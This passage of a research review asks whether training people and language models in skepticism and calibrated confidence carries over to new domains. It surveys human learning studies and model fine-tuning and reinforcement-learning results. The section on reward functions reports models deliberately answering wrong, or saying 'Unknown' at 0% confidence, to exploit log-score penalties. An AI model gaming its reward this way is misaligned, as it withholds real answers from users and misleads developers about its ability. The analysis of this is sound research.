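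Van Peppen and colleagues randomly assigned students to four groups to test whether help improved their scores on transfer problems. The first group worked without help. The second saw a hint that the rules of logic from the lesson were relevant. The third got the hint and had to write down the rules they remembered before starting, and the fourth got the hint and a sheet listing the rules. If students had failed to recognise that the lesson applied, all three kinds of help should have raised their scores. If they had forgotten the rules, the sheet should have helped most. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on near or far transfer, in the laboratory or the classroom. The researchers conclude that students remembered the rules and knew they were relevant, and that the main obstacle was applying them to new problems.

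This is an argument by elimination from a null result, so its strength depends on how large an effect the experiments could have missed. If help had a small effect, the laboratory experiment had a 47% chance of detecting it and the classroom experiment had a 25% chance. Both were very likely to detect a medium effect. Some evidence also suggests that memory played a part. Among laboratory students who had to write down the rules, those who remembered more did better on the Wason tasks (a correlation of 0.34), but this pattern did not appear in the classroom.

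It was also unusually easy to recognise that the training applied to the test, because the video ended by saying that its principles apply to other reasoning tasks, and the test followed within minutes. Gick and Holyoak's readers had no reason to connect a fortress with a tumour, so the two experiments don't really conflict. Outside a classroom, a person who has learned some logic must first notice that it applies to a news item, and may still fail to use it.

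Performance on the Wason task was also hard to improve. Lehman and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Patricia Cheng and others in which neither an intensive session on conditional rules nor an entire logic course helped, but brief instruction about obligations did. People find the task much easier when they can see the rule as a permission or a duty, such as needing a signature on any receipt above $20, because they already know how to check for rule-breakers. A 2018 experiment by van Peppen's group suggests that transfer also depends on which task is taught and which is tested. *Easier Said Than Taught* (Yang, 2026), a review of research on college students, reports that training that included Wason tasks improved performance on syllogism and probability problems more than training on those problems improved performance on Wason tasks. The later experiment tested only the less promising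 direction. Someone who trains a model on medicine and tests it on law could do the same, so they should also train on law and test on medicine.

Van Peppen's design would be easy to copy with models. A tester could give the health-trained model a forged citation with no help, with a reminder that its training is relevant, and with the full list of checks. If the reminder is enough, the model learned the skill but doesn't use it unprompted. If the model fails even with the list, more reminders won't help.

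### Teaching a rule along with examples

The best evidence for far transfer comes from Richard Nisbett and his collaborators, who taught statistics. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, started with the law of large numbers, the rule that larger random samples tend to represent their population better. People readily apply this rule to dice, but they will conclude from two bad test results that someone is bad at mathematics.

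Fong and colleagues divided 347 adults and high-school students into five groups. The first learned the rule from a four-page explanation and watched the experimenter draw samples of red and blue gumballs from an urn. The second read three worked examples about measurable things, such as sporting or academic results. The third did both, which took about 25 minutes. The fourth read a one-sentence definition with a brief example, and the fifth got no training. Everyone then explained their reasoning on 18 everyday problems, 15 of which called for the rule.

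| Training | Answers that used statistical reasoning | Share of those that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Explanation of the rule | 56% | 67% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% |

The problems came from three domains: obvious games of chance such as slot machines, measurable things such as car repairs, and matters of taste such as which college someone will like. People used statistics more often on chance problems (75%) than on taste problems (33%). But training increased their use of statistics by about the same amount in all three domains, even when every worked example came from the measurable domain. In a second experiment, 166 undergraduates learned the rule with examples from just one domain, and again they improved no more in that domain than in the others. To explain these results, an identical-elements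 account would have to count the rule itself as the shared element, and the rule is much more abstract than rectangles.

Fong and colleagues used seven problems to test whether people had learned when the rule applies or had just learned to complain about small samples. Each problem offered a chance to misuse the rule, for example by dismissing a large sample as too small. On four of them, misuse was rare or equally common in all the groups. On the other three, trained people misused the rule about 16% of the time and untrained people about 10%. If correct uses of the rule count as hits and misuses as false alarms, d′ on those three problems was about 1.1 without training and 1.2 with it. Training therefore hardly improved discrimination, and most of the change would be a lower threshold for invoking the rule.

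This calculation is rough, since it combines different problems and picks the three with the worst results. The quality of the answers also suggests that training did more than make people quicker to mention sample size. If that had been its only effect, the additional statistical answers should have been poor and the share of good answers would have fallen, but it rose from 54% to 71% with full training. People got better at using the rule, though they also showed some tendency to overuse it.

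The conditions favoured transfer. The instructions told trained people that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, so they didn't have to think of it themselves. That made transfer easier than in daily life, though it doesn't explain the gains, because encouragement and a one-sentence definition had no effect on their own. Fong and colleagues also chose problems that some untrained people could already answer statistically. They warn that they might have found less transfer with narrower domains, such as sport alone, or if they had tested people later.

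To remove the cues, they had an interviewer phone students on an introductory statistics course, supposedly for a survey about sport. Half of the 193 men were called in the first week of the term and half in the last. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The statistical answer is that an exceptional season is partly due to luck, which seldom repeats. Of the students called in the first week, 16% gave such an answer, compared with 37% of those called in the last. On a question about early-season batting averages, the shares were 50% and 70%.

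The course had no effect on two other questions, and Fong and colleagues could not explain why. One of these questions asked students to criticise a study that claimed marriage harms athletes' performance. Of the four questions, it was the most like judging a claim in the news.

Fong and Nisbett tested the effect of delay in 1991. They taught people the law of large numbers with examples about either sport or ability testing, then tested them on one of the two subjects, either immediately or two weeks later. People tested immediately did as well in the untrained subject as in the trained one. Those tested two weeks later did just as well in the trained subject but worse in the untrained one, though still better than people with no training. An immediate test therefore overstates how well the training transfers. The comparison with models is loose, since a model's weights don't fade over two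 weeks, but later training on other material could have a similar effect.

Longer training has more specific effects than the old belief in formal discipline suggests. Lehman and colleagues compared first-year and third-year graduate students in four fields at the University of Michigan, then tested the first-years again two years later. Medicine and psychology produced large gains in statistical reasoning and in spotting confounded causes, such as a school that gets good results because it admits clever pupils. Medicine, psychology and law improved reasoning about "if p, then q". Chemistry improved none of these. Differences in intelligence or rigor are an unlikely explanation. Lehman and colleagues attribute the results to the rules each field teaches. Medicine and psychology deal with uncertain causes, law deals with permissions and obligations, and chemistry mostly deals with causes that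 always produce their effects. Students didn't choose their fields at random, but testing the same people twice makes it harder to attribute the gains to who enrolled.

### General skill or subject knowledge?

Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about what such results mean. Robert Ennis and other generalists hold that some thinking skills work in every subject. Whether you read about medicine or history, you can ask if the source is credible, what the argument assumes, and whether the conclusion follows. If they are right, schools can teach these skills directly. John McPeck, the best-known specifist, replied that thinking is always thinking about something, and that what counts as a good reason differs between fields. André Tricot and John Sweller go further, arguing that humans evolved to acquire truly general problem-solving abilities without instruction, and that teaching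 can add only knowledge of particular domains.

Willingham sides mostly with the specifists but concedes part of the generalist case. He agrees that a conflict of interest makes an argument suspect in any field, but he argues that knowing such a principle is often not enough to use it. Everyone can learn that a control group should match the treated group in every respect but the treatment. However, no two groups match in everything, so the experimenter needs knowledge of the field to tell which differences matter.

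Checking sources has the same difficulty. Willingham's example is a 1779 letter in which General George Clinton asks George Washington for supplies. Anyone can learn to ask who wrote a document and why. But a reader who knows nothing about the American Revolutionary War can't tell whether Clinton had reason to exaggerate.

Much of experts' skill depends on knowledge of their specialty. Willingham cites research in which neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases and technical writers couldn't write newspaper articles. Even professional philosophers, whose training is as close to pure reasoning as any, changed their judgements when the order and wording of the questions changed. Willingham adds that experts working in a neighbouring field still do better than novices, so some skill does transfer.

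Nisbett's experiments are hard to reconcile with the strict specifist view, since a 25-minute lesson on gumballs and sport improved reasoning about which college to choose. They fit the milder version better than they first appear to, because most people know enough about colleges and baseball to see what would count as a sample, but few know enough about cardiology to do the same.

A large language model's pre-training has already covered medicine, law, history and sport. If lack of subject knowledge is what stops people from applying a general principle, models should transfer skepticism better than people do. Broad knowledge won't help if the obstacle is recognising a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form. The experiment by Dong and colleagues is discouraging because their models' better judgement about tools did not carry over, and it seems unlikely that ignorance of the subject matter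 was the only reason.

Recent research hasn't settled the dispute, and Willingham calls it uncertain. Yang concludes from 31 articles that near transfer is achievable when teachers build critical thinking explicitly into a subject, but that far transfer remains "elusive". Yang's narrative review doesn't pool figures, so it doesn't measure how large the difference is. In one study it describes, students in physics laboratories repeatedly compared their data with a model and decided what to change. They became 12 times as likely as other students to propose or make improvements to their methods, and the habit persisted in a laboratory course the following year.

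Another study, by Tiruneh and colleagues, tested how far critical thinking carries over from the subject in which it is taught. Students in Ethiopia took an eight-week course on electricity and magnetism. One group worked on problems with critical thinking principles pointed out explicitly, a second worked on the same kind of problems without the principles, and a control group had neither. Both of the first two approaches improved critical thinking about the physics in the course. Only the explicit approach also improved results on a test further from the course material, and the three groups did equally well on everyday problems.

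## Training people to judge their confidence and check sources

Critical thinking courses teach many things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them transferred. Psychologists have also trained people in two narrower skills that match what developers want from a skeptical model: judging how likely their own answers are to be right, and checking who is behind a claim.

### Rewarding people for accurate confidence

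Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, reported the most hopeful result on confidence. They had 61 people look at pairs of images, say which was brighter, and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. Each person made 2,160 judgements over eight training sessions. After every 27 judgements, the experimental group earned points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, while the control group earned points for how difficult a comparison they could manage. Software adjusted the brightness to keep everyone right about 75% of the time, so confidence ratings could not become more accurate just because the task got easier.

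Before and after the training, everyone also did a memory task, in which they picked which of two words or shapes they had seen earlier. The experimental group's confidence scores rose about as much on the memory task, which nobody had trained on, as on the brightness task. The control group's scores fell.

This apparent transfer to a new task was measured by one minus the Brier score, which people can raise without learning anything about themselves. Carpenter and colleagues treated the four ratings as a 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% chance of being right. Someone who is right 75% of the time scores 0.64 on average by always answering 2, and 0.81 by always answering 3, without knowing which answers are wrong. The experimental group did become more confident, and did so in the first training session.

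Carpenter and colleagues measured the level of confidence separately from the M-ratio, which measures how much of the evidence behind a decision is reflected in the person's confidence. Both increased, but the data were inconclusive about whether either increase carried over from the brightness task to the memory task. M-ratios on the memory task were high from the start, which may have left little room for improvement.

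Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, doubted that even the trained task had shown real learning. They pointed out that the first session, which served as the baseline, offered no reward for good confidence ratings, and that the meaning of the scale later changed. In the first session, a person who was guessing would sensibly choose 1, for "very low confidence". Under the scoring rule introduced in training, 1 meant certainty of being wrong, which is rare when choosing between two images. A guess now belonged between 2 and 3, so ratings had to rise. People would then use mainly two ratings instead of four, which is easier to do consistently, and this alone could raise the M-ratio.

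The original data fit this explanation. The experimental group's advantage appeared abruptly between the baseline and the first training session. After that, the group's M-ratio did not improve significantly more than the control group's, despite seven more sessions of feedback.

Rouy and colleagues then repeated the experiment with rewards in every session and a scale that always ran from 50% to 100%. Compared with the original control group, the new group showed no gain in M-ratio, and the data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one. This is only moderate evidence against an effect, so the original claim is unproven but not refuted. The researchers stopped recruiting at their first planned check, with 18 usable participants out of 69 who had started, and they acknowledge that rewards in the first session may have left people little room to improve.

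A much larger experiment had similar results. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* tested 518 adults, about half of whom learned after each judgement whether they had been right. After seven days, the feedback had not improved their ability to see differences or to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. It did improve their calibration, apparently because people adjusted how they used the confidence scale.

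An adjustment like that can carry over to another task. In *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, people practised either telling letters apart or judging the colour of dots, and the researchers manipulated their feedback to raise or lower their confidence. This also shifted their confidence on the task they had not practised, while their accuracy stayed the same. Dong's group found a similar pattern in language models, where the threshold carried over to other benchmarks but discrimination did not.

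### Is there one ability to train?

If a single ability produced people's confidence in every domain, improving it in one domain should help in all of them. *Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people judged their own performance on vision, memory, and trivia about nutrition and the world economy. People who judged themselves well in one domain tended to do so in others, but the domains shared at most 15–20% of the variance. The rest was specific to a domain or due to measurement noise.

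The link was weakest between nutrition and economics, even though the questions had the same format and difficulty. Lund and colleagues suggest that people have different expectations of how much they know about each subject. For example, someone may know that they are bad at economics but wrongly believe that they understand nutrition.

*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* used ten tasks and found a more orderly pattern, with a weak general ability and separate clusters for perceptual and cognitive tasks. On either account, subjects share only a modest ability through which training on one could help with another. But these findings are correlations between people, and they don't show what training would do.

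In *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs* (2025), Hoogervorst, Banellis and Allen asked 330 people how good they thought they were in several domains, before and after a set of tests. People who were confident in one domain were usually confident in the others. After the tests, they thought less of their abilities overall, but the change in each domain depended on how well they had done in it.

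### Calibration courses

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) taught calibration directly, giving people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements each, with detailed feedback after every session. Calibration improved a good deal, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. The learning carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result.

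If people had been getting better at sensing which answers were likely to be wrong, we would expect them to keep improving with practice. But someone who learns that they should have said 75% instead of 90% can apply that correction at once, and has little more to learn from the next two thousand questions.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, separated the two kinds of learning by training each in a different group. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. Some students then saw a graph of their own calibration, with advice on it. Others heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and the rest did an unrelated task. Everyone judged new slides afterwards.

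| Training | Overconfidence, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Discrimination, hard slides (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on calibration | 19 points → 11 | 4 points → −2 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Art history lecture | 18 points → 18 | 4 points → 11 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| None | 19 points → 17 | 5 points → 2 | 0.055 → 0.056 |

Feedback made students less confident, and on the easy slides they ended up slightly underconfident. It had no significant effect on discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination on the hard slides and raised the share of correct answers there from 57% to 71%, but it made students more overconfident on the easy ones.

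These results make transfer look less likely. The lesson that helped students tell likely answers from unlikely ones was about art, so it would not help in a chemistry exam. The lesson about confidence could in principle apply to any subject, but it changed only how confident students were overall.

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, show how such a lesson can do harm. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. The course taught analysts to start with very wide ranges, assume that each answer was wrong, and explain why it might be. Both tests asked about city populations. Analysts judged statements true or false and gave their confidence, and they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right figure.

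The analysts began overconfident about their ranges and underconfident about their true-or-false answers. The course made them less confident in both formats, which improved their calibration on the ranges but worsened it on the true-or-false questions. Their accuracy on the true-or-false questions fell from 80% to 76%, though the change was not quite significant. This drop alone should have reduced their underconfidence, so their confidence must have fallen by more than their accuracy did.

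Averaged over the two formats, overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but that final figure combines underconfidence of more than 12 points in one format with slightly more overconfidence than that in the other. Analysts who improved most in one format were no more likely to improve in the other, even though both drew on the same knowledge of cities. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course shifted the analysts' bias without improving their self-monitoring. They had no untrained group, but taking a second test seems unlikely to lower confidence this much by itself. They also note that the course covered overconfidence far more than underconfidence, and training examples for a cautious model could easily have the same imbalance.

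*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested whether calibration training carries over to a new subject when the question format stays the same. The participants were 54 current and recent students at a school of petroleum engineering. They gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer, first for general knowledge questions and later for petroleum engineering questions. Between the tests, about half the students received feedback on their overconfidence.

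Among students who got the feedback, the share of ranges that contained the answer rose from 42% to 59% on new general knowledge questions. On petroleum engineering questions it was 50%, so about half the gain seems to have carried over. But students without the feedback did just as well on those questions, which suggests that none of the gain carried over. Babadimas and colleagues conclude firmly only that any transfer was far from complete. Two students who failed a quiz on the feedback ended up in the untrained group, which weakens the comparison a little.

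Training on varied tasks may help calibration transfer to new ones. Babadimas and colleagues cite 1961 work by Adams and Adams, who trained people on several different tasks and found that their calibration also improved on a separate task, though by less than on the trained ones. Babadimas and colleagues relate this to the research on analogies, where a second example also helped.

### Forecasting tournaments

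The strongest case for teaching people better judgement comes from tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a Russian missile test or a no-fly zone over Syria. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a lesson of less than an hour that the organisers gave to randomly chosen forecasters on one team. It taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models, and watch for common biases.

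Each year brought new questions on many subjects, and trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all four years, by roughly 6% to 12%. Having competed in an earlier tournament did not significantly improve scores by itself. As with the lessons on the law of large numbers, people benefited from learning a rule, not just from repeating the task.

The effect also lasted in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), which analysed almost 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. The study found that an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, although the absolute reduction was small because forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points overall. The training warned against excess caution as well as overconfidence, while the analysts' course mostly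 neglected excess caution.

Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that probability training improved both calibration and resolution (also called discrimination), so it did more than shift people's confidence. This is the best evidence from humans that a short general lesson can make people more discerning across many subjects.

The forecasting tournaments made transfer easier in several ways. Every question had the same form, so the tournaments tested transfer to new subjects but not to new tasks. Forecasters could also look things up and revise their estimates for months. In some years trained forecasters made more updates per question, and Chang and colleagues found that this accounted for part of their advantage. A model that gets only one attempt at an answer is at a large disadvantage because it can't revise. The analysis also excluded anyone who attempted too few questions, so its results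 describe the more persistent forecasters.

### Looking up the source

Teaching people to be skeptical of others' claims takes a different kind of lesson. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study it closely, so a professional design or a respectable name could mislead them. The fact-checkers soon left the site and opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind it, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading.

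Wineburg, Joel Breakstone, McGrew and colleagues then turned the habit into six 50-minute lessons and tested them with 499 students in high-school government classes. In *Lateral reading on the open Internet* (2022), they report that students who had the lessons improved more at judging online sources than students in ordinary classes. The tests used material from outside the lessons, so the skill carried over to new topics, but the task was the one students had practised. Students also knew from the test questions that there was something to check, so the results can't show whether they would check a video that a friend sends them outside class.

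Lateral reading has a better chance of transferring than most critical thinking skills because it requires little knowledge of the subject. A reader who knows nothing about paediatrics can still look up who runs a paediatric association. The search can also increase the reader's trust if the source turns out to be good, so the method doesn't simply raise the reader's threshold for believing a source. A language model can do the same only if it has a search tool and uses it. Without one, it has to rely on what it learned about the source in training or on how the text looks, and judging by appearance is how the historians and students went wrong.

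### Warnings that make people doubt everything

Most misinformation training doesn't involve looking anything up. Inoculation, the best-known approach, teaches people manipulation techniques by exposing them to small, harmless examples, as the game *Bad News* does. In a reanalysis, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that its players mostly became more doubtful of all news.

Other interventions have the same side effect. Emma Hoes and colleagues, in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), ran survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation they tested reduced belief in false claims, but also made people more skeptical of true ones. The harm outweighs the benefit when most of the news people see is true.

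Researchers who develop inoculation reject the criticism that it only makes people more doubtful. In a 2025 meta-analysis based on signal detection theory, Almog Simchon and colleagues, including the inoculation researchers Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, pooled 33 experiments with about 37,000 people. They found that inoculation helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more doubtful overall. Another group of inoculation researchers reported in 2024 that adding exercises with feedback to the games improved discernment and made the effect last longer.

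Part of the dispute is about what people should learn to detect. Many inoculation experiments use posts that researchers wrote with or without a manipulative technique, and people can get better at spotting the technique without getting better at spotting falsehoods. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2024) separated these skills in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, which reports five studies with 7,286 people. They wrote versions of true and false headlines with and without emotional manipulation.

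Inoculation helped people recognise the manipulation, but it didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones. Adding a reminder to think about accuracy improved their discernment, mainly because they believed more of the true headlines. A short reminder also fixed the problem with the briefing that Guo's group gave to Gemini.

### Four predictions for models

These results, together with those on critical thinking, suggest four predictions for a model trained to be skeptical.

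The model should improve most on new questions from the subject it trained on, less on related subjects, and least on unrelated ones. This prediction has the broadest support from studies of people, including both calibration and memory training. The exceptions are the lessons on the law of large numbers, where people tested immediately afterwards improved equally in all subjects. The prediction would be wrong if a model trained on medicine improved its discrimination as much in law as in medicine.

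**Varied practice will widen transfer.** A model trained on 1,000 questions from each of five subjects should do better on a sixth than a model trained on 5,000 questions from one. Both models need the same total number of questions, or the test will only show that more training helps. There is less human evidence for this prediction, mainly Adams and Adams's work, the research on analogies, and the forecasting lessons, which used general principles but never compared varied practice with narrow practice.

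**Changing the task will reduce transfer more than changing the topic.** The intelligence analysts improved on range questions but got worse at true-or-false questions about the same cities, whereas forecasters' skill with one format carried over to dozens of subjects. But the petroleum students lost half or all of their gain when only the subject changed, and Lund's group found the weakest link between two subjects with identical formats. This is the most likely of the four predictions to be wrong.

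Some apparent gains will only be a higher threshold for accepting claims. Calibration courses, feedback and warnings about misinformation have all made people more doubtful without making them more discerning. The human results also suggest that a higher threshold transfers to more distant domains than an improved ability to tell true claims from false ones. If so, tests in the domains furthest from the training will be the most misleading, because the model will still be more cautious there even when most of the improvement in its judgement has disappeared.

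### Where models differ from people

Training people is an imperfect analogy for training models, and some of the differences favour models. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants made at most 2,200 judgements, while a developer can train a model on tens of thousands. People's learning levelled off after one round of feedback, but a model's might continue, particularly if the feedback shows which answers were wrong and not just how many. But the extra practice could also teach the model more of the quirks of the training set.

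A model also uses the same weights for every subject, so training it on medicine changes weights it uses for law and history. The effects can spread without the model having to recognize, as a student might, that an old lesson applies. This may make useful transfer easier, but unwanted doubt can spread the same way. People can limit a habit they learned in class to the classroom, but it isn't obvious that a model will limit its doubt to the subject it was trained on.

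People also respond to being in an experiment. Carpenter's participants changed their ratings when the rewards and the scale changed, and students may answer more cautiously because they have guessed the point of the lesson. A fine-tuned model has no such motives to account for, although it can learn to produce whatever its scoring rule favours.

Finally, developers can copy a model, train each copy differently, and test every copy on any subject and format they like, without practice on one test affecting the next. Rouy's group had to draw its conclusion from 18 people and a control group borrowed from an earlier experiment. With models, researchers can measure the effects of the same training at every distance from the training task, so they have much less reason to test at only one distance.

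## Training a model to state its confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, were the first to teach a language model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on elementary mathematics and used its accuracy on each type of question as the confidence it should state. If GPT-3 got 40% of one type of multiplication right, for example, its target was 40% for every question of that type. Its confidence stayed moderately well calibrated when they tested it on other types of question. Surface features such as the size of the numbers could not explain this. Lin and colleagues found evidence that this calibration depended on internal patterns from pre-training that correlate with uncertainty.

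The test covered only mathematics, so any transfer was between fairly similar tasks. GPT-3 could also learn from the targets only which types of question it tended to get wrong, not which questions within a type it was likely to miss. Later researchers have tried to fix both problems, some by giving the model better examples to imitate and others by rewarding it for stating its confidence accurately.

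### Learning from agreement between answers

Steyvers and colleagues built a separate target for each question from the model's own behaviour:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its output, and find its most common answer. If that answer appears eight times, the consistency score is 0.8.
2. Take all the questions with the same score and work out how often the most common answer was right. This share is the target confidence. On academic questions, a consistency of 0.8 might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%.
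3. Add or subtract up to five percentage points at random.
4. Fine-tune the model to give its most common answer followed by the target confidence.

The random adjustment in the third step did not affect the scores, but it made the model use a much wider variety of confidence values. On trivia, GPT-4.1-mini gave 81 different values with the adjustment and 12 without it. The training doesn't teach the model the correct answers, so the model can learn how reliable it is without learning more about the subject. After training, it needs only one attempt at a question to produce a confidence value, instead of ten.

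When the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on school mathematics alone, its ECE on new questions in that subject fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The next table gives the results of training on all three subjects together.

| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (trained) | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics (trained) | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
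| Trivia (trained) | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law (new) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

AUROC rose on all three new tests, but ECE fell by only 0.03 on average and got worse on common misconceptions.

The shortage of easy training questions may be one reason, and the second step of the method suggests another. On new questions, the model can still estimate how consistently it would give an answer, but it learned from the training questions how accurate answers are at each level of consistency. A guess was right about 10% of the time on most of the academic questions, which had ten options, but half the time on the misconception questions, which had two. A model that has learned to give guesses very low confidence will be underconfident on a two-option test, even if it correctly identifies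 which answers are guesses.

A myth that a model repeats ten times out of ten also gets a perfect consistency score. The second step lowers the target for all answers with that score together, so it can't separate the myths from the facts.

### Rating one answer or comparing two

The same researchers also trained models to compare two questions. The model saw both, had to pick the one it was more likely to get right, and then answered both. During training, the correct choice was the question with the higher consistency score. This training raised the chance of picking that question by 12 percentage points in the trained subjects and 7 in the new ones, so comparing carried over to new subjects rather better than rating did.

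Practice at comparing did not make the models better at rating single answers in the new subjects. Their AUROC fell by 0.02 and their ECE did not change, and neither result was significant. Models that had practised rating became 2 points worse at comparing. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn two separate routines instead of two ways of expressing one sense of uncertainty.

The model may fail at the comparison task partly because it has to choose before it answers either question, so it can only go by how hard the questions look. When it rates an answer, it has already written that answer and can take it into account. Having the model answer both questions before it chooses would show how much of the failure comes from the order.

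Training on both tasks together worked better than training on rating alone. In the new subjects, it raised AUROC by another 0.03 and lowered ECE by another 0.04. On medicine, for example, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.79. ECE on common misconceptions fell from 0.18 to 0.13, though this was still worse than the 0.10 the model had before any training.

Meta's Llama-3.1-70B showed the same failure to transfer between the tasks, and joint training improved its ratings by similar amounts. But joint training made it worse at comparing than training on comparison alone did. In the new subjects, it picked the more consistent question 66% of the time, down from 69%. Joint training therefore does not dependably give a model one general sense of its own reliability.

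Training on several subjects also seemed to help. Models that practised comparing in one subject improved little or not at all in the others, and some got worse, such as the one trained on trivia and tested on school mathematics. Models that practised in all three subjects improved on questions about medicine and misconceptions. This fits the prediction that varied practice widens transfer, but it is weak evidence because the models trained on three subjects presumably saw about three times as many examples, and the researchers tested them on different questions from the models trained on one.

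### A reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning needs no target confidence, because the model can try out different numbers and learn from the reward. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If q is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

R = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual reward for being right, and the second subtracts the Brier score.

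Suppose the model has a 0.3 chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 0.9, it earns 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, which averages −0.27. If it states 0.3, it earns 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, which averages 0.09. With the usual reward, which only counts right answers, it would average 0.3 in both cases, so training would not discourage overconfidence.

A model that states confidence q and has a chance p of being right earns p² − (q − p)² on average. It does best by stating q = p, which earns it p², so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone doesn't reward choosing the likeliest answer, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer to every question and stating 0% confidence each time.

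The log score is another common way to reward honest probabilities. It adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If a model with a 0.3 chance of being right makes a real attempt, its best report is still 0.3, but the log score then subtracts 0.61 on average, so its expected total reward is 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31. The model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence close to zero, which earns about 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its average penalty for an honest report is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right, and this is always smaller than the average reward of p for trying.

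Models do learn to exploit this. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family with several rewards. For one set of questions, the researchers removed some of the accompanying source paragraphs to make the questions harder. The table shows how many of these questions the model got right.

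| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and log score | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the log score, a model gets a higher expected score by answering wrong on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. With a double Brier score, the threshold is 50%. Accuracy therefore fell by the largest proportion on hard questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user.

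RLCR gives the Brier score the largest weight that avoids this incentive, so a developer can't make the model more careful simply by increasing the penalty. The log score can also work. When Tan and colleagues reduced its weight to about 0.19, accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained on correctness alone.

### How far the reward carries

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the questions ranged from answerable to nearly impossible. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, analysed its uncertainty and stated its confidence. The researchers tested it on six other question sets covering mathematics, science, trivia and common sense.

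| | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, plus a second model that rates the answers | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered ECE on HotpotQA only because the model's accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, closer to its confidence, which was far too high. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse.

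RLCR improved AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA and by 0.14 elsewhere, so nearly all of the gain in discrimination carried over. This is much better transfer than Steyvers's group found, and it goes against the prediction that improvement shrinks with distance from the training subject. Calibration carried over much less well, and the RLCR researchers acknowledge that calibration error in new domains is often still high.

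Another of their tests added up a model's confidence in the different answers it gave to the same question on different attempts. When only one answer can be right, the total should be no more than 100%. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%, but on other datasets they were often higher because the model was still too sure of contradictory answers.

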